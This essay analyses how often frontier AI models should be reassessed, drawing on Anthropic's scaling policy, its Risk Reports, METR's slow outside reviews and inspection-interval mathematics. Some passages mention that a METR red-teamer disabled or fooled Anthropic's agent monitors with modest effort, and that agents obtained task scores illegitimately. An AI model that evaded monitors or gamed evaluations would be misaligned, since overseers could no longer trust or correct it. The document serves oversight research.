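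A model also met the standard once it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompting and better software for running it as an agent. Anthropic measured this in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate how much these methods added to the model's capabilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment at any other time.

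Unlike the compute trigger, Anthropic's six-month calendar rule also covered new ways of bringing out the abilities of an unchanged model. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, can exempt an unchanged model from its six-monthly updates. Once Anthropic had approved the safeguards for its more dangerous models, it had to reapprove them only once a year, but it also had to define signs that they were still working and monitor for those signs.

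In the same document, Anthropic estimated how fast leading models had improved between 2018 and 2024. Computation had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training had contributed a factor of about 3, though this last figure was an informal estimate. Computation and algorithms together come to roughly 12-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute rises fourfold in a little under seven months, so assessments would be due about as often under the compute trigger as under the six-month calendar trigger. If progress were twice as fast, an assessment would be due after about 3.4 months under the compute trigger, but still after six under the calendar trigger.

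At threefold a year, six months of improvements after training multiply a model's effective compute by only about 1.7. The calendar rule therefore prompted a full assessment after a much smaller estimated change than the fourfold increase in the compute trigger. That margin seems sensible, because nobody could measure these improvements well. They would have to reach 16-fold a year to multiply effective compute by four in six months.

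Anthropic wanted to finish a full assessment within about a month of either trigger. At the estimated rate, its models could improve by a further factor of about 1.2 during that month, turning a fourfold rise into nearly fivefold. The 2023 policy had included a margin that could cover this, because evaluations were supposed to show that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level of ability.

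Such a margin works for airliners because engineers have measured how fast cracks grow. Anthropic found that it could not use its own techniques to predict the size of the margin with any confidence, and it dropped the requirement in October 2024. Instead, staff made informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next assessment.

One rule did depend on how close a model was to a threshold. If the model was just below it, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Castro and Landesa's inspection rule similarly uses shorter steps as damage approaches the limit.

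### Risk Reports and the updates between them

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing the fourfold trigger with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, 2026). Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models together, and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must present its evidence, estimate the overall risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

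Anthropic made the change when its test results were becoming less conclusive. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A precise trigger for testing is less useful if the test results are inconclusive.

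A powerful new model could go unexamined for some time between Risk Reports, which could be up to six months apart, so Anthropic added two kinds of update. If it released a model significantly more capable than any in the latest report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the analysis. It also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model was in scope. Staff could have been using the model long before that determination, so if it took two months, the public might wait three. The rules also set no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable", so Anthropic decided when an update was due.

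Anthropic revised these rules twice in the following months. Version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in May 2026, changed its approach to the updates, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, contains the current wording. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly, including in the system cards it publishes with new models. Under version 3.0, it compared the new model only with those in the latest Risk Report, so a second release of similar strength would have needed another discussion.

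The rule for internal models now covers a model only if it might pursue harmful aims of its own in high-stakes work or might automate AI research. Version 3.0 also counted the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may have left this out because outsiders cannot use an internal model to make weapons, although someone who stole the model could.

Version 3.4 also introduced a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A Risk Report has to be complete only up to that date. Anthropic said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain applicable for several months, which is hard if staff must add last-minute changes. As in 2024, Anthropic gave up some speed for quality, though on a smaller scale.

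With reports every six months, the newest one can now describe Anthropic's models as they were seven months earlier. If each report is complete only up to a month before publication, a risk that arises at a random time takes four months on average to appear in one, instead of three. The extra month mostly affects outsiders who rely on the reports, because Anthropic can act on its findings before publishing them.

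Anthropic has not said how it will choose between three months and six. Unlike the Queensland proposal for railway track, the policy does not link the date of the next report to the last one's findings. Irregular gaps do little harm in themselves. If the gaps were spread evenly between three and six months, the average time from a fault arising to the next report would be about 4% longer than with a report every four and a half months.

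The age of the evidence could matter more, because the policy requires a Risk Report to include evaluations of every model it covers but sets no limit on how old those evaluations may be. Anthropic could therefore publish a report on time using tests run before users found better ways to draw out a model's abilities. The six-month rule in version 2.2 required a new full assessment in that situation.

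On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page, which still had version 3.4 at the top of the list.

### Other developers' schedules

Few developers have committed to a schedule for evaluating their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including how often each company would evaluate its models. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for evaluation frequency.

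Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to specify both a fixed period and a change in computation. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising evaluations every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools, a commitment much like Anthropic's calendar rule.

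Google DeepMind relied on triggers and scored 10%. Stelling and colleagues objected that it waits for somebody to notice a jump in capability. The objection is strong because developers discover many new abilities by testing for them. A developer that tests only after noticing a new ability may learn of it too late, like a hospital that tests its generator only after it has failed to start.

Google DeepMind did better on changes outside the model, scoring 50%, the highest of the 12 companies. The company considers information that does not come from testing a particular model, including how much AI is speeding up its own research. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less.

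OpenAI's framework sets a numerical threshold for reaching a dangerous level of ability, but not for running the next test. The threshold is met if AI speeds up research so much that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and if this pace lasts for several months. The wait makes a false alarm less likely, but it allows a lot of progress in the meantime when progress is fast. Three months at that pace would bring as much progress as 15 months in 2024.

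Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what their frameworks promised, and they point out that a company may carry out a promised process badly or not at all. A high score for frequency therefore doesn't show that a company's tests are good. A company that rushed its tests every three months could have scored as well as one that took six months over them. A separate criterion covered how well companies explained their methods for bringing out a model's full ability. OpenAI scored highest on it, with 90%, and Anthropic scored 75%. Exposure depends on both the interval and the quality of the tests, so neither score alone is enough to compare two companies.

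Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 kept a fixed period between reassessments but dropped the change in computation as a trigger, so it would probably score lower on the same criterion.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Anthropic's experience before 2026 supports some flexibility, because its precise rules went out of date quickly. By October 2024 it had abandoned the three-month interval, the sixfold buffer, and a rule that set aside 1% of computation for elicitation. The inspection models also give little reason to insist on an exact reassessment date.

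Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had reached a higher threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. The new policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause, and it lets the company report a high risk and explain why it is going ahead. If this makes staff more willing to report bad news, assessments could become more likely to reveal problems. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow.

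But the same flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments. Without a deadline in months, Anthropic could not have reported in 2024 that its evaluations were three days late. Outsiders can't tell whether an update is late when the deadline depends on Anthropic deciding that a model is significantly more capable. A company under commercial pressure may also take longer to make that decision if the answer would be inconvenient. For reasons like these, Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to promises that leave room for discretion.

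Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic judges its own progress. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covered an extremely capable model and had significant redactions. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, the power to request a review in other cases. Anthropic also has an outside firm check about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That check could reveal a missed six-month deadline, but it does not assess whether Anthropic's judgements were right.

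The blogger thezvi objected to the change itself, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A schedule that a company can rewrite gives outsiders less assurance than the same schedule in law. Williams and Freund note that California's SB-53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risks, and that these appear to contain broadly similar information to the Risk Reports. If so, the law requires some of the same information more often than Anthropic's own policy does.

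The weakest part of the current rules is the trigger for updates, because it depends on the company's own decision about a model that outsiders may never have seen. A fixed deadline would help. Anthropic could still publish early but promise an update within, say, 60 days of first using any new internal model for research, whatever it decides about the risks. By the exposure formula's logic, this would limit the wait without forcing staff to rush a full Risk Report.

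Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Their role is closer to that of sensors on a machine than to a scheduled inspection, and they could notice a stronger internal model before Anthropic has decided whether it is in scope.

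## One risk report and its outside review: when assessment takes months

Starting a hospital's generator takes a few minutes, so the checking model can treat the test as instantaneous. Assessing an AI system can take months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its last review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report almost four months after the date the report describes. Anthropic had published the report as part of its promise to release one every three to six months. If a safety claim is already false when such an assessment begins, people can keep relying on it until the assessment ends.

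### From 15 July to 10 November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low".

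| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 July | Last day the report covers | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 20 October | METR reviews the section on misalignment | 97 |
| 5 November | METR reviews the section on automated research | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | 118 |

METR's two reviews differed greatly in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. For the November review, METR also had extensive non-public data and spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic. By the time that review appeared, Anthropic had already published a system card for a newer model, Claude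 Mythos 5.1, and the card for Mythos 5.2 followed four days later.

### Had progress doubled?

The November review concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold by observing or expecting as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more. Meeting the threshold is an early warning and does not mean that catastrophe is likely. Anthropic's planned responses include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats in it.

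In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

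METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "less than two" was accurate but gave readers little idea how close the company was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Cotra drew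 on METR's separate estimate of Anthropic's progress up to October, so this does not settle whether the July models had crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements can both be true, because the system card was about a single model and the filing was about where the company expects its research to go.

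METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already warned in the 2 November version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If it had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the announcement came at least 118 days late.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

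METR described the important redactions in general terms, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't evaluate it. The redacted material includes forecasts of how future models will perform. Anthropic's 10 November announcement relies on expectations about future models, so the public can't judge whether the announcement came too early or too late.

### The February report and its review

METR had published its review of the same section of the February 2026 report on 8 May. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before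 fully automating it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had happened since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. Waiting therefore improved the judgement, but people had been using the model in the meantime.

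METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before the results of faster research show up in finished models. The review appeared 68 days before the August report's coverage date, early enough to affect the report, and Anthropic discussed leading indicators in it.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports also took weeks or months. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft of a pilot report on sabotage by its models on 20 August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October. METR (2026) took less time to review a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic completed on 11 February 2026, and had finished by 12 March.

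| Report | Days from report to METR's review |
| --- | --- |
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 29 |
| Risk Report, February 2026: automated research | 73 |
| Risk Report, August 2026: misalignment | 67 |
| Risk Report, August 2026: automated research | 83 |

The last two figures exclude the 30 days between the coverage date and publication.

### Adding the assessment time to exposure

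Luss and Kander's *Inspection Policies when Duration of Checkings is Non-Negligible* (1974) extends the checking model to checks that take significant time. The owner has to count that time as part of each cycle, and its effect depends on whether the system stays in use during the check.

Suppose each check puts the hospital's generator out of service for a day. Being without a backup costs $200,000 a year, or about $550 a day, so the cost of a check rises from $1,000 to $1,550. The square-root rule then gives a best interval of 4.7 months, up from 3.8.

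An AI model usually stays in service during an assessment, so the main effect is on exposure. Let L be the time from the date an assessment describes to the date its result is available. Adding L to the exposure formula for standby generators, in which r is the detection probability, gives

T·(1/r − 1/2) + L

Taking T as 180 days, L as 113 and r as 1, this comes to 90 + 113 = 203 days. The next table compares ways of reducing it:

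| Schedule | Exposure, no misses | Exposure, half of faults missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T = 180 days, L = 113 days | 203 days | 383 days |
| Halve T to 90 days | 158 days | 248 days |
| Halve L to 56.5 days | about 147 days | about 327 days |

If assessments miss no faults, halving L reduces exposure more than halving T does. Even daily assessments would leave an exposure of about 113 days if each took that long. But if assessments miss half of all faults, halving T reduces exposure more, because the next chance to find a missed fault then comes after 90 days instead of 180. On these figures, halving L is better only if an assessment catches at least 89% of faults. As before, the formula assumes that misses are independent.

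Halving T to 90 days would also make the assessments overlap. Each would begin 23 days before the previous one ended, so METR's recommendations would arrive too late for the next report. Anthropic also could not use the latest result to choose the next assessment date, which is what the Queensland researchers proposed for railway track.

The square-root rule can put a value on a faster assessment. With L included, the cost per year is

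c1/T + c2·h·(T/2 + L)

The term with L does not depend on T, so a slow assessment does not change the best interval, but it does make every undetected fault more expensive. At the best interval, the yearly cost of assessments equals the yearly cost of T/2 days of exposure per fault, or 90 days if the best interval is 180 days. Halving L saves 56.5 days of exposure per fault, so a developer could pay up to 63% more for each assessment that took half as long.

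The formula also leaves out any delay before a fault shows up in the evidence. In the filing, Anthropic said much of its evidence on acceleration came from "lagging indicators" and admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. The diesel generators' failure records had a similar weakness. By counting expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic can act before the lagging evidence arrives, but it will sometimes act on a wrong forecast.

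### Whose judgement counts

Anthropic finished its own assessment much sooner than METR did. For anyone who accepted the published report, L was at most 30 days, which gives an exposure of 120 days instead of 203. Anthropic's managers presumably knew the findings even earlier. L therefore depends on whose assessment people wait for before acting.

A company's quick assessment may be less reliable than an outsider's slow one, since the company has a stake in the result. Suppose Anthropic's assessment catches 70% of faults after 30 days and METR's catches all of them after 113. The exposure would be about 197 days with Anthropic's assessment alone and 203 with METR's alone. With both, it would be about 145 days, because Anthropic would catch most faults early and METR would catch the rest in the same round. An outside review can therefore be useful even if it is too slow to be the main safeguard.

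That benefit requires someone to act on the outsider's findings. METR can publish its opinion, within the limits Anthropic sets on confidential information, but it cannot order Anthropic to change anything. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

The delay probably did little direct harm, because METR and Anthropic agreed that the July models posed a low risk. If METR had found a high risk, its warning would have come 83 days after Anthropic published a reassuring report.

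### What an assessment costs

Outside staff time seems to be a modest part of the total effort. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, which covered both the review and the separate estimate of progress. The evaluators held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and took no payment.

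METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Doing an assessment the size of the autumn one twice a year at all four companies would take about 220 person-weeks a year, or roughly five people working full time. This estimate covers only one of several kinds of risk and excludes the companies' own staff, who have to run most of the tests, write the reports and answer the evaluators' questions.

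Computing costs are harder to estimate. Anthropic gave METR free tokens in the autumn, and METR used most of them to analyse data. Anthropic bears the larger expense of testing the models. For a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and added only a few tests of its own. It also had answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff, and it called the result a preliminary assessment.

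Access may be harder to obtain than staff or computing. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computation between safety and other work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Yet reviewers with access can find problems that a written report would not reveal. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). Anthropic was not monitoring the researcher's notes, which would have revealed the plan.

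A developer can avoid the exposure from a new model by waiting for the assessment before releasing it, but it then loses time L on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, about two weeks after a preview that the US government had asked it to limit so that assessments could take place, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*. Waiting for a review as slow as METR's in November would have taken 83 days, even with the company's own report already finished. A developer could instead hold a model back for a short check and begin the longer review at the same time, so that people would be exposed only to the faults the short check misses.

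## Capability that doubles between reviews: where the models break

To set an inspection interval, an owner needs a hazard rate that stays constant or changes with age in a known way. AI models improve so quickly that the hazard rate for claims about them may do neither. If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every 105 days, it can double twice in the seven months that may pass between the date one of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes and the publication of the next.

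### How fast models improve

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It gives AI agents more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

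The newsletter Understanding AI lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. METR's graph of models from 2024 to 2026 shows a doubling time of 105 days, at the fast end of that range.

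The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times and for people who failed the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

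However, some doublings of task length require a larger gain in ability than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty, so the unevenness affects the early part of the trend more than recent models.

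The tasks are also tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If safety claims fail because of what models can do in real work, the hazard may be rising more slowly than the benchmark trend suggests.

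### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

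Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the initial increase in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

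Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted key material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public benchmark figures therefore provide good support for "faster than before" but much weaker support for "twice as fast".

### If the hazard doubles every 105 days

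Suppose that the hazard rate of a safety claim doubles every 105 days, as task length does on METR's graph. Nobody has measured this rate, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as likely to make a safety claim false. Suppose also that the optimal interval between reassessments is 180 days today, and that the cost of a reassessment and the harm from an undetected fault stay the same.

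Under the square-root rule, the hazard must quadruple to halve the best interval. That takes two doublings, or 210 days, so after t days the interval is

T = 180·2^(−t/210)

If the interval between assessments starts at 180 days and halves every 210 days, it shrinks to 90 days by day 210 and 45 days by day 420. It falls below 77 days, the eleven weeks METR spent working with Anthropic, at about day 257 (210·log₂(180/77) ≈ 257). From then on, an assessment that long would still be under way when the next was due.

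A developer might instead limit the chance that a claim becomes false between one reassessment and the next. When intervals are short, this chance is about h·T, so T must halve each time the hazard h doubles. When they are long, the hazard also rises appreciably before the next reassessment. Adding it up over the interval gives

h·(105/ln 2)·(2^(T/105) − 1)

where h is the hazard at the start of the interval. If the developer sets its limit so that the interval is again 180 days today, the two rules give these results:

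| Days from now | Hazard, relative to today | Least-cost interval | Interval under a fixed risk limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 180 days | 180 days |
| 105 | 2 | 127 days | 115 days |
| 210 | 4 | 90 days | 68 days |
| 315 | 8 | 64 days | 38 days |
| 420 | 16 | 45 days | 20 days |

The least-cost interval shrinks more slowly than the fixed-limit interval because the least-cost rule lets risk rise. Reassessing more often costs more, so the developer shortens the interval only enough to offset part of the extra hazard. By day 420, the chance of a claim becoming false before the next reassessment is about 2.4 times what it was at the start. The fixed limit allows no increase in that chance, so its interval has to shrink enough to offset all of the extra hazard. Once the fixed-limit interval is short, it halves about every 105 days.

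The least-cost column gives the interval that suits the hazard on each date. The hazard keeps rising during that interval, so the reassessments should come a little sooner. Keller's formula, which allows for this, puts the first five on days 141, 237, 310, 369 and 418. The gaps between them shrink from 96 days to 49.

If a developer kept reviewing every 180 days, its yearly cost would be only 25% above the minimum after 210 days, but slightly more than double the minimum after 420 days. The minimum itself doubles every 210 days, so even with a perfect schedule, a developer's yearly cost would be four times as high by day 420 as at the start.

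These figures leave out the wait for results. If each assessment takes 77 days and misses nothing, the exposure is 90 + 77 = 167 days at the start and about 22 + 77 = 99 days by day 420. The wait then accounts for more than three quarters of the exposure, and reassessing more often could cut it by at most about 22 days.

### Other growth rates

The date on which the interval falls below 77 days depends heavily on how fast the hazard grows:

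| Hazard doubles every | Least-cost interval falls below 77 days after | Fixed-limit interval does so after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 105 days | 257 days | 187 days |
| 129 days | 316 days | 215 days |
| 158 days | 387 days | 250 days |
| 210 days | 515 days | 312 days |

The second row uses METR's fit since 2023, and the third uses the slow end of that fit's confidence interval. The last row would apply if the hazard grew only with the square root of task length. A developer whose least-cost interval today was 90 days instead of 180 would have much less time, 47 days in the 105-day case.

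Halving the time an assessment takes would delay the problem by 210 days in the 105-day case. METR's quickest review of an Anthropic report took 29 days, and at that speed the least-cost interval would not become too short until day 553.

Underestimating the hazard's growth rate does more damage the longer it continues. Suppose a developer plans for a hazard that doubles every 210 days when it actually doubles every 105. After 420 days, the developer's review interval is twice as long as the best one, and its total cost is 25% above the minimum. After 840 days, the interval is four times as long as the best one, and the total cost is more than twice the minimum. If the developer had misjudged only the starting hazard, its interval would stay wrong by the same factor.

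The growth rate may also change. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress. Training computation also drives progress, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace alone. Researchers also need computation for experiments, so in Cotra's simple model, which weights labour and experiments equally, researchers' labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra guesses the current figure is about ten, because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. If better models keep raising that figure, each doubling of capability could take less time than the last.

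Suppose each doubling of the hazard takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 105 days. The least-cost interval then falls below 77 days on day 238, instead of day 257 with a constant doubling time, so the acceleration hardly matters at first. But all the doubling times together add up to only 1,050 days, so the hazard would become infinite in less than three years. Its growth would have to slow before then. An exponential or accelerating trend can help choose the next few review dates, but not a schedule for several years.

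### Jumps at new releases

Users get a new model's abilities all at once, whereas metal loses a little strength on every flight. Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Smooth growth with a doubling time of 105 days would have raised the time horizon by only half over those two months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to write working code and allows no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the other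 three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and so train models on them.

Analysts disagree about whether Anthropic's recent progress includes a similar jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that METR's data fit well with a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz thinks that a jump with no lasting acceleration was a defensible reading of the public models alone, but that the internal models rule it out. Both could be right about what different people experience, because Anthropic's staff use a series of slightly better models, while customers see only the ones it releases.

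If the hazard comes mainly from releases, reassessments are best timed to releases. Suppose a developer releases a model every 105 days, and each release has a 10% chance of making a safety claim false. Reassessments every 105 days, on dates unrelated to the releases, would leave each false claim in place for 52 days on average. If the same number of reassessments were perfect and each was finished before a release, no release would leave a false claim in place. The interval between reassessments would need to shrink only if releases became more frequent.

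Timing reassessments to releases works only if each reassessment takes less time than the developer needs to build the next model. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 followed about ten weeks later. An eleven-week assessment begun on 1 September would have ended after the new system card was published. This schedule also doesn't account for techniques that outsiders discover between releases, or for staff who use a model before its release.

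### No return to the starting point

When a hospital replaces an old generator with a new one, the hazard drops and the hospital can return to the long early inspection intervals. Fixing and reassessing a model doesn't let a developer do the same if its next model is more capable. In the 105-day example, a developer that returned to its original 180-day interval on day 420 would wait four times as long as it should.

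Without renewal, the usual way to calculate the best interval also fails. The models for pumps and pipes divide the expected cost of a cycle by its expected length, which gives the long-run average cost only if every cycle resembles the last. A developer can instead minimise the total cost over a limited time, as Regol and colleagues did when they planned retraining over eight periods, but must then forecast how the hazard will change during that time.

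### What a clean record is worth

Hope Hospital's staff had cards recording 80 pressure transducer breakdowns, but an AI developer may have no record of the catastrophic failures it most wants to prevent. If the hazard were constant, a long enough record without failures would still be reassuring, because each further year without one would lower the highest hazard consistent with the evidence.

Old records are worth much less when the hazard grows. In the 105-day example, the hazard s days ago was only 2^(−s/105) of today's, so a day without failure then counts for only that fraction of a day now. If the developer adds up an unlimited past, it gets

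∫₀^∞ 2^(−s/105) ds = 105/ln 2 ≈ 151 days

A failure-free record of any length is therefore equivalent to at most 151 failure-free days at today's hazard, and the most recent year accounts for 138 of them. From such a record, the developer can be 95% confident only that the current hazard is below about 7.2 failures a year, which is far too high to be reassuring.

Developers could pool their records. Twenty similar models with perfect records would reduce the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.36 a year. But this assumes that the models fail independently and at the same rate, and a new technique for bypassing safeguards might work on all twenty.

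Developers can also record minor failures and near misses, which are more common than serious failures. They would then need to know how often a minor failure leads to a serious one, and that proportion might rise as people give AI agents more important work.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

A developer with no recorded failures can act when a measure of capability reaches a threshold, much as a railway tamps a track that has shifted too far. To do this, the developer must be able to estimate the model's current capability.

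METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, or over a year of progress at a doubling time of 105 days. A company that planned to add safeguards at 24 hours could not have told from this result whether it still had months to act or was already months late.

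Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agent had obtained the score illegitimately. Checking for this takes time. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation could in theory finish in a day, but METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. By October 2026, several newer models had no published time horizon.

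*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. It is similarly hard to tell whether Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a doubling of the pace, has been met, because METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above that.

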